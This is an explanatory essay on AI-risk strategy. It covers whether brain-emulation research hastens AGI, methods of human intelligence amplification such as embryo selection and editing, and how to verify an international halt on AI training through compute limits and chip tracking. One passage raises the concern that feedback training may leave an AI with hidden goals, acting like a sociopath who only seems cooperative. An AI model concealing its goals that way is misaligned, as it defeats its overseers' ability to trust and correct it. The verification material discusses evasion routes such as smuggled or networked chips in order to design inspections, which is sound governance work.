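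Benson-Tilsen thinks research on brain emulation would leak even if a single well-funded group did all of it in secret and planned to release nothing until it had a complete emulation. The project would last many years, its staff would move to other jobs, and outsiders could learn a lot from hearing that something was possible. The likely size of the project also makes secrecy harder. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, includes an estimate that scanning one human brain in a year would take roughly 1,500 to 4,000 workers at the peak. Benson-Tilsen does think a secret race to finish a human emulation might be worth trying if another group had already discovered the brain's dangerous algorithms but had not yet turned them into AGI, because the project would then have less to leak and less left to do.

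With a perfect scanner, researchers could also copy a brain without learning any general principles, by recording and simulating every atom. Benson-Tilsen says this would fail in practice, but admits that he mostly asserts it. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, gave a better reason in the comments on the post. Even the fastest modern computer cannot run the 1972 video game Pong in real time by simulating every transistor. Simulating a brain in comparable detail would be hopeless, so researchers have to learn which details they can leave out.

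A commenter pointed out that AI developers can already inspect every number inside a language model and still have no theory of intelligence. A detailed copy of a brain might be just as uninformative. Benson-Tilsen replies that developers would not need a theory, because they could use a copied piece of brain as a component and train it. Any method that can copy a whole brain can also copy a patch of cortex.

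Researchers could also try to emulate only the brain's fast electrical signals. This would leave out the most dangerous part, plasticity, which is the changes in neurons and their connections that let a brain learn. Benson-Tilsen thinks the result might behave like the original person for thirty seconds or a minute, but could not form new concepts or lasting memories. He expects it to be about as useful as a language model, which people already have. An emulation without plasticity would reveal less that could speed up dangerous AI, but it could not do the long research projects people want emulations for.

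A last option is to use machine learning where researchers cannot measure how part of a brain works. They would train an artificial substitute for that part until the whole model behaved correctly. Neuroscientists already do something like this with fruit flies. Benson-Tilsen cites two models from 2024, one fitted partly to behaviour and the other trained to perform a task.

His case against this option is his strongest. It is much easier to train a component to be useful than to train it to work as the human original did. A patched emulation might seem human for half a minute, then become less so as its artificial parts learned differently from the originals. The more gaps researchers filled this way, the less reason they would have to trust the emulation as a copy of a trustworthy person. They would also have shown AI developers how to combine brain data with ordinary training. More data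 could reduce the problem by ruling out substitutes that work differently from the original, but researchers use substitutes because they lack that data.

### Does AI actually borrow from the brain?

Benson-Tilsen cites Flourish, a company with $500 million in funding, as evidence that AI developers want the brain's algorithms. He quotes one of its neuroscientists, who wants to collect data at several scales "to support the discovery of the core algorithm" of the brain.

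SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) gives the same funding figure, with about a fifth from Bezos, at a valuation of $2.5 billion. The Ukrainian news site РБК-Україна, in *ChatGPT може стати застарілим*, reports that Flourish is buying electron microscopes to study cortical columns, small units that repeat across the cortex, and wants to apply the principles it finds to computer chips. The company expects a full artificial counterpart of the brain to take seven to ten years, but plans to sell its first products much sooner. It concedes that it has no results yet, according to bb.lv's *Владелец 219-миллиардного состояния Безос создает искусственный мозг* (2026). All three outlets rely on an article in Wired, so they do not confirm one another.

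Flourish shows that investors will pay for a search for brain algorithms. But the search may fail, and the company may not need anything from emulation projects, since it is collecting its own data. A small emulation project would also add less to the danger if a much richer company is already looking for brain algorithms, so Flourish's existence weakens the case against such a project. Benson-Tilsen replies that an unusually insightful team could still make discoveries that others missed.

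Some supporters of emulation hope for this kind of borrowing. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, the person who led a major 2025 report on brain emulation describes emulations as tools for studying nature's computational solutions "so that we might deploy them elsewhere."

So far AI has borrowed little from neuroscience. Benson-Tilsen agrees, and thinks this is because neuroscience has not yet advanced far enough to offer much. If he is right, the record is little guide to what would happen once it had. The clearest recent transfer is a software tool rather than an insight into how the brain learns. Google Research's *Ten years of neuroscience at Google yields maps of human brain* describes TensorStore, which Google's engineers wrote to manage enormous brain images and which machine-learning developers now use widely.

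### Byrnes's case for mapping drives

Byrnes argued in 2023 that connectomics, the part of emulation research that maps a brain's neurons and the connections between them, would probably reduce the risk from AI. Better maps would help whole brain emulation, but his main argument does not depend on anyone finishing an emulation.

Byrnes's argument depends on his own theory that the brain has two kinds of machinery. The cortex, the cerebellum and some connected regions run large learning algorithms, which begin with little knowledge and build up an understanding of the world. The hypothalamus and brainstem, deep in the brain, form what he calls the Steering Subsystem. Among other jobs, they produce innate drives such as hunger and loneliness, and they calculate the reward signals that guide what the learning regions pursue.

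Byrnes thinks researchers should understand the steering part of the brain before the learning part, preferably long before. He thinks the reverse order would be dangerous because developers could then build AGI that learned as people do without knowing what reward signals make a brain compassionate. They might sincerely want the AGI to be compassionate but would not know how to make it so. Yet most neuroscientists with a talent for algorithms study the learning regions.

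A wiring map helps more with steering because the brain's steering and learning parts have different structures. The cortex uses roughly the same learning algorithm everywhere, so a small sample shows most of what wiring can reveal about that algorithm. Researchers already have a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex and tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex. A map of the rest would mainly record what one animal had learned, much as the numbers in a trained AI model record the results of training but give only limited evidence of the training method.

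The Steering Subsystem, by contrast, consists of a few thousand small groups of neurons, each with its own function. Byrnes estimates that researchers carefully characterise about ten of them a year. At that rate, characterising them all would take centuries. A complete map would show which groups to study first, though it would not explain what each one does.

Byrnes agrees with Benson-Tilsen about projects that aim at a complete human emulation. Without other details, he would weakly guess that such a project is harmful. They disagree about projects that only make maps. Benson-Tilsen thinks these might be helpful, but that publishing a connectome would probably make partial emulations much easier to build. He also points out that the human cortex may differ from the mouse cortex in ways that would give AI developers new ideas.

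Byrnes and Benson-Tilsen disagree more deeply about alignment. AI companies can build a powerful AI without knowing how to give it good drives, so Byrnes expects them to neglect that question unless safety researchers work on it. Benson-Tilsen suspects research safe enough to publish will also be too shallow. A mind that can change itself might abandon the drives its designers gave it, and he doubts anyone can understand this problem without understanding intelligence. He would rather delay AGI as long as possible through treaties, professional norms and social stigma. Byrnes thinks a lasting halt to basic AI research is extremely unlikely, and would accept a small chance of speeding up AI in return for a good chance of learning something important about alignment.

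Benson-Tilsen also thinks funders could not tell which projects would improve safety enough to justify speeding up AI. Researchers have often promised a lot of safety for a little acceleration. Byrnes agrees that this history is a reason for suspicion, but thinks each case should still be examined.

### Five mammal brains

*Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, by Marblestone and Payne, turns this idea into a proposal that the US Congress spend $150 million over five years on complete connectomes of five small mammals, all of which would be published. Byrnes played some part in bringing the essay about. Both authors have a professional interest in the field. Payne runs E11 Bio, which develops cheaper ways to map brains, and Marblestone co-founded the organisation behind E11 Bio.

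Two of the brains would come from laboratory mice, one male and one female. The others would come from a prairie vole, which forms monogamous pairs, a tree shrew, which is highly territorial, and a naked mole-rat, which lives in cooperative colonies. Researchers could compare the brains to look for the circuits responsible for these social differences. Marblestone and Payne hope these circuits would help AI developers design better reward signals. Developers now rely heavily on human ratings of a model's answers, but Marblestone and Payne think training on these ratings may change the model's behaviour without changing its hidden goals. They compare such a model to a sociopath who has learned to seem cooperative.

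Nobody has yet turned a mammal's reward circuit into a reward signal that makes an AI considerate. A vole's attachment to its mate is also very different from concern for strangers, and Byrnes worries that human social drives may differ in important ways even from those of chimpanzees. By studying five rodents and their relatives, researchers might learn how social drives work in general without learning about the ones they most need to understand.

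The plan would also publish far more than Byrnes's argument requires. Each map would include the cortex, and the benefits that Marblestone and Payne list include neuromorphic chips and training in "brain-inspired AI engineering." This hardly matters if Byrnes is right that a cortical map adds little, but if he is wrong, the project would give every AI developer the data that Benson-Tilsen fears. A project limited to the hypothalamus and brainstem would keep much of the expected benefit with less of that risk, although it would miss some connections between drives and learning.

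### The one-day estimate

The 2026 memo's central estimate is that spending $100 million on WBE before AGI would bring AGI forward by about 0.8 days, with a range of 0.2 to 4 days. The calculation comes from an appendix written mostly by Claude, an AI model, and the memo presents it as rough.

The memo multiplies two fractions. The first is neuroscience's share of future AI progress, which it puts at 3%, with zero as the single most likely value. The estimate comes from sorting twenty major advances in AI by how much they drew on neuroscience. Only two drew on it strongly, the original idea of a neural network and a type of network used for images. Five drew on it weakly, and thirteen not at all. Neuroscience's share came to about 20% on a generous reading of the whole history, about 5% over the past fifteen years, and almost nothing over the past five.

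The second fraction is the project's share of the relevant neuroscience. If the world spends $1 billion to $2 billion a year on research into how brains compute, $100 million is about 7% of a year's spending. Multiplying 3% by 7% gives 0.21% of a year, or about 0.8 days. This result doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. If AGI is further away, the $100 million is a smaller share of all the neuroscience done before then, but there is also more AI progress for neuroscience to speed up, and the two effects cancel out.

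Elsewhere the memo puts spending on the same research at $2 billion to $4 billion a year, which would roughly halve the estimate. A much bigger problem is that the calculation treats a dollar spent on emulation like any other dollar spent on this research, which assumes that Benson-Tilsen is wrong. He argues that emulation projects are unusually dangerous because they seek the mechanisms that make brains intelligent.

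The memo also considers a sudden breakthrough. It supposes a 20% chance per decade that neuroscience will supply a missing idea and bring AGI five years closer. That averages one year per decade, which is the source of the 10% in the high estimate. But one project could matter more than its share of spending suggests. If $100 million raised the chance of such a breakthrough by one percentage point, it would bring AGI closer by an expected 1% of five years, or about 18 days.

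Even a single day could matter. The memo estimates that the same $100 million would reduce existential risk by only about 0.0003 percentage points, because emulations would probably arrive too late to help. If an extra year before AGI would reduce the risk by one percentage point, losing 0.8 days would increase it by about 0.002 percentage points, roughly seven times the benefit. On the memo's figures, spending on WBE would do more harm than good if an extra year reduced the risk by more than about 0.14 percentage points. These figures give Benson-Tilsen's conclusion some support, although they suggest that the harm would be tiny.

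### Observations that would decide between these views

The most direct evidence would be an AI system that gained an advantage from a mechanism discovered in brain data. It would have to outperform ordinary systems with the same computing power and training data, since a company could call almost any design brain-inspired. One convincing success by Flourish or a competitor would suggest that 3% is too low. Repeated failure with excellent data on the cortex would be strong evidence against Benson-Tilsen's view, because the lack of borrowing could no longer be explained by neuroscience having too little to offer.

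If such a mechanism did appear, its bearing on Byrnes's case would depend on how researchers found it. He expects them to learn how the cortex works from small studies of its circuits, with or without complete maps. A learning algorithm that they could recover only from a whole-brain connectome would undermine his case.

Research on small animals could show how long the dangerous interval between partial and complete emulation might last. Researchers have had the complete wiring map of a tiny worm, *C. elegans*, for nearly four decades and still cannot emulate it faithfully, which suggests a long interval. The fruit fly, whose complete wiring map is much newer, is a harder test. If a model built from measurements alone could learn over several days as a real fly does, researchers might not need machine learning to fill many gaps. If models kept working only after researchers trained them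 to perform, Benson-Tilsen's objection to emulations patched with machine learning would look right.

The case for mapping drives needs a different test, in which researchers would find a circuit behind some social behaviour, write down the reward signal it calculates, train an AI with that signal and see whether the AI behaves better in situations that weren't in its training. Under Marblestone and Payne's schedule, labelling the reward circuits would begin in the third year.

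## Could people be made intelligent enough, soon enough, to help?

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen opposes research on whole brain emulation (WBE) and would rather make living people more intelligent. His *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024) compares ways to do this. One advantage, in his view, is that the skull limits the size of a living brain. AI developers could enlarge a piece of an emulated brain and run thousands of copies, which nobody can do with a person. Intelligence amplification is therefore less likely to produce a dangerous AI by accident, but it lacks the speed and copying that make emulations attractive.

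Most serious proposals would change the genes a child starts life with. Others would alter adult brains with gene editing, drugs or implants. Companies already sell embryo selection, but its effect is small, and the methods that might have a large effect do not yet work in humans.

### Why more intelligence might help

In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that alignment is probably solvable, but not by people as they are now. They think today's researchers cannot reliably tell a real solution from one that only seems right, and compare these researchers to alchemists, who were confident they were learning to turn lead into gold. In most sciences, researchers can recover from such errors because experiments eventually expose them. With superintelligence, the first serious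 error could kill everyone, so researchers would have to get the answer right mostly by reasoning.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that Einstein worked out general relativity from very little evidence. They suggest that people one or two steps beyond him might notice when they were rationalising and stop expecting ideas to work when they won't. In their view, AI could not take these people's place, because an AI able to solve alignment would already be dangerous and nobody could check its answer. Enhanced people would start with ordinary human motives, and they would not need to be superintelligent themselves to design a safe superintelligence.

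Enhanced people might reduce the risk even if they never solved alignment. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, a call for collaborators on the same website, suggests that they could design better treaties and institutions. They could also speed up medicine and other sciences, which would weaken the case for rushing to build AI.

Benson-Tilsen (2025), in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, adds an argument called the reversal test. He says that making people less intelligent would not lower the risk from AI, and that it would be a strange coincidence if the present level of intelligence were exactly the best one. He concludes that more intelligence would probably lower the risk. The first premise is doubtful, because a less intelligent humanity might have taken centuries longer to learn how to build AGI, or might never have learned.

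His better argument is that making AGI safe depends more on difficult ideas than building it does. Developers can fail to build AGI many times and learn from each failure, but they may get only one chance to build it safely. If so, extra intelligence should help more with safety than with building AGI.

The proposals call for different amounts of extra intelligence. On the usual IQ scale, the average is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people vary, is 15 points. In his overview, Benson-Tilsen aims for many people to be seven standard deviations above average, or an IQ of 205. Only about one person in a trillion would reach that level naturally, so probably nobody ever has. Elsewhere he counts a gain of 30 to 50 IQ points as strong amplification.

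### Embryo selection

In IVF (in vitro fertilisation), doctors fertilise eggs in a laboratory and transfer an embryo to the womb. If a couple has several embryos, a laboratory can read each one's DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the small statistical effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait. The parents can then choose the embryo with the highest score. Compared with choosing at random, the expected gain in IQ points is

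gain = m × 15 × r ÷ √2

Here n is the number of embryos, m is the average maximum of n random draws from a standard normal distribution (1.54 for ten embryos), and r is the score's correlation with IQ within families. The formula divides by √2 because siblings' scores vary less than those of unrelated people.

A score that explains 10% of the variance in IQ has a correlation with IQ of √0.10, or about 0.32. Selecting the highest-scoring of ten embryos gives a gain of 1.54 × 15 × 0.32 ÷ 1.41, or about 5 IQ points.

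In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) estimated a gain of 11.5 IQ points from the same choice among ten embryos. They assumed that predicted IQ would have a standard deviation of 7.5 points among a couple's embryos. A score that did this would explain half of the variance in IQ, five times as much as in the example above. The gain is only a little over twice as large because it grows with the square root of the variance explained.

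Current scores fall between these two cases. The preprint *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability* describes a score that explains 16.4% of the variance in a reasoning test among unrelated people. Such figures can partly reflect upbringing, because parents who pass on favourable variants may also provide a favourable home. Embryos from one couple would share a home, so choosing between them depends on how well a score predicts differences between siblings. The review *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk* found that scores for cognitive and behavioural traits lose the most accuracy when used to compare siblings.

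The new score kept about 88% of its predictive strength within families. *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026), a journal article, reports this result from 4,642 pairs of siblings in UK Biobank, a large British health study, and 736 pairs from a second group. The result implies a correlation of about 0.36 and a gain of almost 6 points from ten embryos. After correcting for the unreliability of the short tests, the researchers estimated a correlation of about 0.45, which implies a gain of about 7 points.

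| Embryos | Score explaining 10% of variance | 2026 score, corrected (r = 0.45) | Shulman and Bostrom's assumption (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 5.2 | 7.3 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 8.4 | 12.0 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 10.9 | 15.5 | 24.3 |

Real couples would usually gain less, since many have fewer than ten embryos and the best one may not survive. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, the independent writer Gwern modelled these losses using data from two groups of IVF patients. With the weaker scores available in 2016, choosing the best of ten embryos would have added about 3 IQ points. After allowing for abnormal embryos, failed implantation and miscarriage, Gwern expected a gain of only 0.4 to 0.7 points.

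The gain is also an average, and any one child could turn out very differently. Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work* describes a 2019 study by Karavani and colleagues, who applied a height score to 28 families with grown children. The child with the highest score was the tallest in only seven families, and was shorter than the family average in five. These were large families, so seven is better than guessing, but the result gives little reason to expect a particular child to excel. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* puts the gain in IQ at about 6 points from ten embryos, and notes that one person's results differ by an average of 8 points when they retake a test within a month. That comparison would matter a great deal to parents but less for a whole population, because random test errors average out and a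 real gain does not.

Nobody has followed selected embryos to adulthood to see whether the predictions come true. *Gattaca as a lens on contemporary genetics* explains that a score may predict less well for future children if they grow up in different conditions from today's adults. Selecting for one trait may also change another, although the 2026 article found no sign of substantial harm from this. A study of breast cancer scores, *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening*, advises against routinely choosing embryos by polygenic screening alone, partly because its long-term effects on children are unknown. Companies are selling the screening despite this, and according to Live Science (2026), there is no agreed standard for how accurate a score must be and little forces companies to reveal which studies they rely on.

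Even a small average gain could produce many more exceptional people if everyone used the method. If average IQ rose by 5 points, the share of people above 145 would almost triple, from about 1.3 to 3.8 per thousand. But if parents selected embryos for 1% of births, that generation would have only about 2% more such people. Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over fifty years.

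### Repeated selection in cultured cells

Choosing from more embryos would give a larger gain. Researchers hope to turn skin cells into stem cells, which can develop into other kinds of cell, and then into eggs. A couple could then have hundreds of embryos. But going from ten embryos to a hundred adds only 3 to 5 points with the scores in the first two columns of the table, because the best of a large group is only slightly better than the best of a smaller one.

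Repeating the selection would avoid this limit. In *iterated embryo selection*, which Shulman first described in 2009, researchers would choose the embryos with the highest scores, turn stem cells from them into eggs and sperm, combine these to make new embryos, and select again. Each round would be equivalent to a human generation, but researchers wouldn't have to wait for children to grow up. If every round added 5 points, ten rounds would add 50. The real total could be lower because selection gradually uses up genetic variation.

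Benson-Tilsen reaches a similar figure another way in his overview. He supposes that researchers could raise a cell's polygenic score by ten standard deviations. A score that explains a little over 11% of the variance in IQ correlates with it at about one third, so IQ would rise by about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points. With the 2026 score's correlation of 0.45, the same amount of selection would add about 68 points. Neither gain would take the child of average parents to an IQ of 205. Both figures also assume that the score still predicts IQ far outside the range in which anyone has tested it.

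Benson-Tilsen considers the choice of genetic variants solved well enough. The main obstacle is the cell's epigenetic state, the pattern of chemical marks and other features that controls which genes are active. Natural eggs and sperm go through an elaborate resetting of these marks. A cell grown in a dish can have excellent genes and still fail to become a healthy baby if the marks are wrong. Benson-Tilsen describes getting the marks right and knowing exactly which state to aim for as open problems.

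Some variants of the method would take fewer steps. Researchers might choose among individual chromosomes, or repeat only the cell division that makes eggs and sperm, without producing an embryo in each round. They would still have to turn the final cell into a healthy embryo. Gwern adds that after many rounds with a mixture of donors, the embryos might be barely related to the people who wanted to raise them.

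### Editing embryos

Gene editing would change an embryo's DNA directly, so the gain would not depend on how many embryos a couple had. However, a polygenic score can predict IQ well without identifying the variants that cause differences in IQ. Many of the variants it uses are markers that people tend to inherit together with the causal variant. Selecting an embryo with the marker therefore usually selects the causal variant too, but editing only the marker would do nothing.

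Each useful edit would also raise intelligence very little, so a large gain would require many edits. Editing tools can damage DNA in the wrong place, and the risk grows with the number of edits. An error in an embryo could affect every cell in the child's body and pass to later generations. To reduce this risk, researchers could edit cultured stem cells, discard the damaged ones, grow the rest and edit again. They would then face the problem of turning a cultured cell into a healthy embryo again.

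There is little direct evidence about how such editing would affect intelligence. The reading list in *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem* includes a 2025 paper by Visscher and colleagues on editing many variants at once, but that paper is about disease. Benson-Tilsen accepts that a child cannot consent to these changes, but replies that the same techniques could make the child exceptionally healthy. That would benefit the child, but it would not protect them from an error that nobody detects until they are ten.

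### Changing adult brains

Methods that worked in adults would avoid both the problem of consent and the wait for a child to grow up. One proposal is to edit variants linked to high IQ into an adult's brain cells. This would require delivering the editing tools safely to an enormous number of cells. Another obstacle is that many of the relevant genes act during childhood, when the brain is still developing. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic estimate of the maximum gain is about two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points.

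Benson-Tilsen also considers transplanting at least 100 million laboratory-grown neurons into a brain. This would require risky surgery, and the new cells would have to form useful connections. Researchers have some evidence that small clumps of human brain tissue can integrate into a mouse's brain, but this is far from showing that a transplant could make a person more intelligent. Another idea is to find the signalling molecules that let children learn so easily and give them to adults. Benson-Tilsen says he has not investigated this enough to know whether it makes sense. He dismisses existing drugs, brain training and better sleep as too weak to create exceptional thinkers.

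### Brain-computer interfaces

A brain-computer interface reads signals from neurons, sends signals to them, or both. Nobody has shown that one can raise a healthy person's reasoning ability. Moving a cursor by thought only requires a computer to recognise what the person intends. To improve someone's thinking, the computer would have to send back signals that helped, and programmers do not know what those signals would be.

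Benson-Tilsen sees more promise in connecting brain tissue to other brain tissue, because neurons already adapt to one another. Long-distance wiring makes up about half of the human brain's volume, compared with about a tenth of a rodent's, which suggests that fast communication between regions matters for thought. An implant might therefore help by linking distant parts of one person's brain, or by linking two people's brains.

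Current implants provide far too few connections for this. Benson-Tilsen estimates that a major effect would probably take more than a million, while implants in 2024 provided fewer than ten thousand. Electrodes also kill more neurons than they record, so adding a hundred times as many could do serious damage. Linking two people might take fewer connections, but they can already talk, and it is unclear how much a faster channel would help them solve hard problems.

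### The twenty-year wait

A child born in 2028 will be twenty in 2048, and few people make important contributions to research before their mid-twenties. Embryo selection could begin now but would yield only a few IQ points, and the stronger methods would start later.

In the comments on *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen's 2026 essay on the case against amplification, someone who appears to be Benson-Tilsen suggests that $200 million to $1 billion might make strong genetic amplification technically possible in five to ten years. The first children would then be born in about 2032 to 2037 and turn twenty in about 2052 to 2057. Another commenter expects regulators to insist on watching a slightly modified generation grow up before allowing larger changes, and roughly guesses fifty years, which would delay the first results until the 2070s.

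Yudkowsky and Soares say that intelligence amplification is not a plan for surviving 2028 or 2032. They argue that even brilliant researchers would need years or decades to solve alignment, so governments would first have to halt the race towards superintelligence. Benson-Tilsen is more willing to bet on AGI arriving late. He thinks it could well come within ten years, but sees a substantial chance that it will take many decades.

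Suppose governments pause AI development for 25 years while a first generation of enhanced researchers grows up, and the yearly risk of catastrophe during the pause is 0.5%, as in the first section. If the researchers then end the acute risk period safely, the total risk is about 12%. If they accomplish nothing and the original ten years at 3% a year follow, it is about 35%. Without a pause, it is 26%. The pause would therefore lower the total risk only if the researchers had at least a 38% chance of success, assuming nothing else useful happened during it.

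That is a demanding condition for a technology that does not exist yet. Other work during the pause or a safer pause would lower the threshold. A method that worked in adults would lower it even more, because the pause could be much shorter.

### Would enhanced people build AI faster?

Many of the most intelligent people now work on making AI more capable, and enhanced people might do the same. In his 2026 essay, Benson-Tilsen explains why they might help AI development more than safety. Open-ended research on new ways to build AGI depends heavily on ideas, so extra intelligence would speed it up. This research needs only ordinary computers, so governments would find it hard to detect. Regulation depends more on persuasion, negotiation and patience, which may not go much faster when some of the people involved are more intelligent.

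Alignment also benefits less than AI development from additional researchers. People improving AI can run experiments to see what works and divide the problems among thousands of colleagues. Alignment researchers cannot yet experiment on the systems that worry them most, and each has to understand many earlier failures before contributing. Benson-Tilsen therefore thinks that alignment would benefit mainly from a few extraordinarily intelligent people, while AI development would also benefit from many who are only somewhat more intelligent than usual. If so, embryo selection is the least helpful form of amplification, since a widespread gain of 5 points would produce far more somewhat smarter people than extraordinarily intelligent ones.

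His replies rely on what highly intelligent people would come to believe. AI researchers do not want to die, and more perceptive ones might recognise the danger sooner. If most of the people whom everyone considered exceptionally clever and well informed refused to build AGI, others would find it harder to dismiss the warnings. He also argues that if society directs talented people into dangerous work, that is a separate problem, which may also take more intelligence to solve. But the enhanced people would be choosing their careers before anyone had fixed the incentives.

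One commenter on the essay roughly estimates that millions of people already have IQs above 145, and says that almost none of them are trying to reduce the risk from AI. This is some evidence against the hopeful view, because it suggests that intelligence may do little for strategic judgement. Benson-Tilsen, who appears to have written the reply, guesses that amplification would still be very valuable, but that influencing other traits would also be important, for example through good parenting. Intelligence might improve judgement more at much higher levels of ability, but nobody has observed people at those levels.

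### Judgement, access and power

IQ is the likely target for amplification because it is easy to measure. Benson-Tilsen compares the danger of raising IQ alone to giving a three-year-old an adult's strength without an adult's self-control. Researchers with far more technical ability but no more humility might trust their own alignment proposals too much, the failing Yudkowsky and Soares want amplification to cure. Benson-Tilsen replies that good judgement depends partly on understanding, so greater intelligence should improve it somewhat. Parents and teachers would have to supply much of the rest.

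Unequal access would create further risks. IVF is expensive, and wealthy families would probably be the first to use any stronger method. Gwern expects that if only current IVF patients could choose among hundreds of embryos, their children would dominate the next generation's elite. Scores also work less well for people whose ancestry differs from that of the original study participants. The 2026 score kept only 66% of its effect in African Americans, which would reduce a gain of 7 points to about 5.

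Benson-Tilsen assumes that everyone should eventually have access to the technology, partly because he thinks reserving it for people of good character would be unfair and impractical. Wide access would let the majority keep up with a reckless minority. Until then, a small first group might grow up together, share blind spots and persuade everyone else to trust it.

Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge the danger of a power grab but think it is manageable if the people chosen are already visibly altruistic, their intelligence rises slowly, and they work in an institution with good incentives. A project could follow that advice with adult volunteers but not with embryos, because nobody can tell whether an embryo will grow up to be kind or want to work on alignment.

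## Could technology make limits on AI development enforceable?

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to halt the race towards superintelligence before anyone relies on enhanced researchers. Governments are unlikely to agree to that unless each can check that the others have stopped too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines verification as the processes and tools that make one party more confident that another is following the rules, usually by detecting violations. Most proposals for verifying AI agreements focus on specialised chips, because developers need thousands of them to train a leading system and only a few companies can make them.

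### Why nobody wants to stop alone

Two rival countries might both be safer if neither built superintelligence, but each may fear that if it alone stops, it will end up weaker and no safer. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) quotes US Vice President Vance giving this reason when asked about pausing dangerous AI development. He said he did not know whether to pause, because China might carry on.

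A country that pauses AI development has reason to fear that its rivals will catch up. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but others didn't, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years.

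*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides enforcement into three tasks for inspectors: making sure that monitored computers obey the rules, bringing newly made chips under monitoring, and finding hidden chips. An agreement can fail at any of these, but the eight proposals the paper compares pay most attention to the first.

### MIRI's turn towards a halt

In 2017, MIRI expected a project with a limited AGI to end the acute risk period. By December 2020, Soares had written that the research programme MIRI began in 2017 had "largely failed." In 2023, MIRI made an international halt its main policy goal. Its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* explains that MIRI had lost hope that researchers would solve alignment in time, while politicians and the public had taken the danger more seriously than it expected. MIRI still thought a halt was very unlikely to save humanity, but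 every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to work.

If governments would not agree to a halt, MIRI wanted them to at least build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to shut down a dangerous project or halt the whole field later.

Lisa Thiergart, who worked at MIRI, disagreed with the new priorities. She wanted MIRI to keep a substantial focus on research, especially technical work that could support regulation, and she later wrote the 2024 verification report with Aaron Scher. A reader of the update also objected, arguing that perhaps only ten to twenty people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, so the lack of progress was weak evidence that the problem was too hard. If so, a short halt might give researchers enough time to try such approaches.

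MIRI's technical governance team published a complete draft agreement in November 2025. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would stop AI from advancing towards superintelligence, for decades if necessary, while people kept using existing systems. Parties would limit how much computing power anyone could use to train an AI, track the chips, and restrict research that could make the limits ineffective. If a country broke the rules, the others could impose sanctions and eventually take stronger action to disrupt its project.

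### Turning a limit into chips and days

Developers measure the arithmetic used to train an AI in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. The draft agreement would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need no approval.

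The ban is strict, with a limit below the roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the leading systems of 2025. The team chose a limit this low because nobody can reliably predict what a new AI will be able to do before training it, and because better methods would make future models more capable with the same amount of computing.

To see what a limit means in practice, an inspector has to know how long a given number of chips would take to reach it:

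days = C ÷ (N × R × 86,400)

C is the amount of training in FLOP, N is the number of chips, R is the number of FLOP each chip performs per second, and a day has 86,400 seconds. The draft's unit is the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. With low-precision arithmetic, an H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and the team assumes it achieves half that in practice. Sixteen H100s would then take about seven days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

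| H100s | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | When inspectors should have registered clusters of this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 4 months | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

This is why the draft would require any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would own that many. Someone with 16 undeclared chips could do a medium-sized run without approval, but a banned run would take impractically long. Linking ten hidden groups of 16 would shorten the banned run to about ten weeks, so the draft also prohibits networking small groups together and restricts research on training across scattered sites.

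### Counting chips

Counting new chips is the easiest part. One company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced AI processors. ASML alone makes the machines that print the chips' finest features, and only three companies make the high-speed memory the chips need. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it to a declared data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would work now, partly because the parties to an agreement could shut down any factory that inspectors could not track.

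Existing chips are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by Epoch AI, a research organisation, that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't always reveal where it is. Epoch identified the facilities that house about 15% of the chips, but it looked only for large facilities and used public sources. Governments could also use tax records, company sales data and intelligence agencies.

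Smuggled chips are a bigger concern because people have already tried to hide them. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even 100,000 could complete a banned training run in about three hours if one project could gather them all in one place.

### Looking for heat and power

Large data centres are hard to hide from satellites. An H100 chip uses about 700 watts, plus power for cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably find facilities that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. These sites have heavy power lines, large cooling systems and a lot of waste heat. An operator could disguise one as an aluminium smelter, which uses a similar amount of electricity, so inspectors would visit smelters too.

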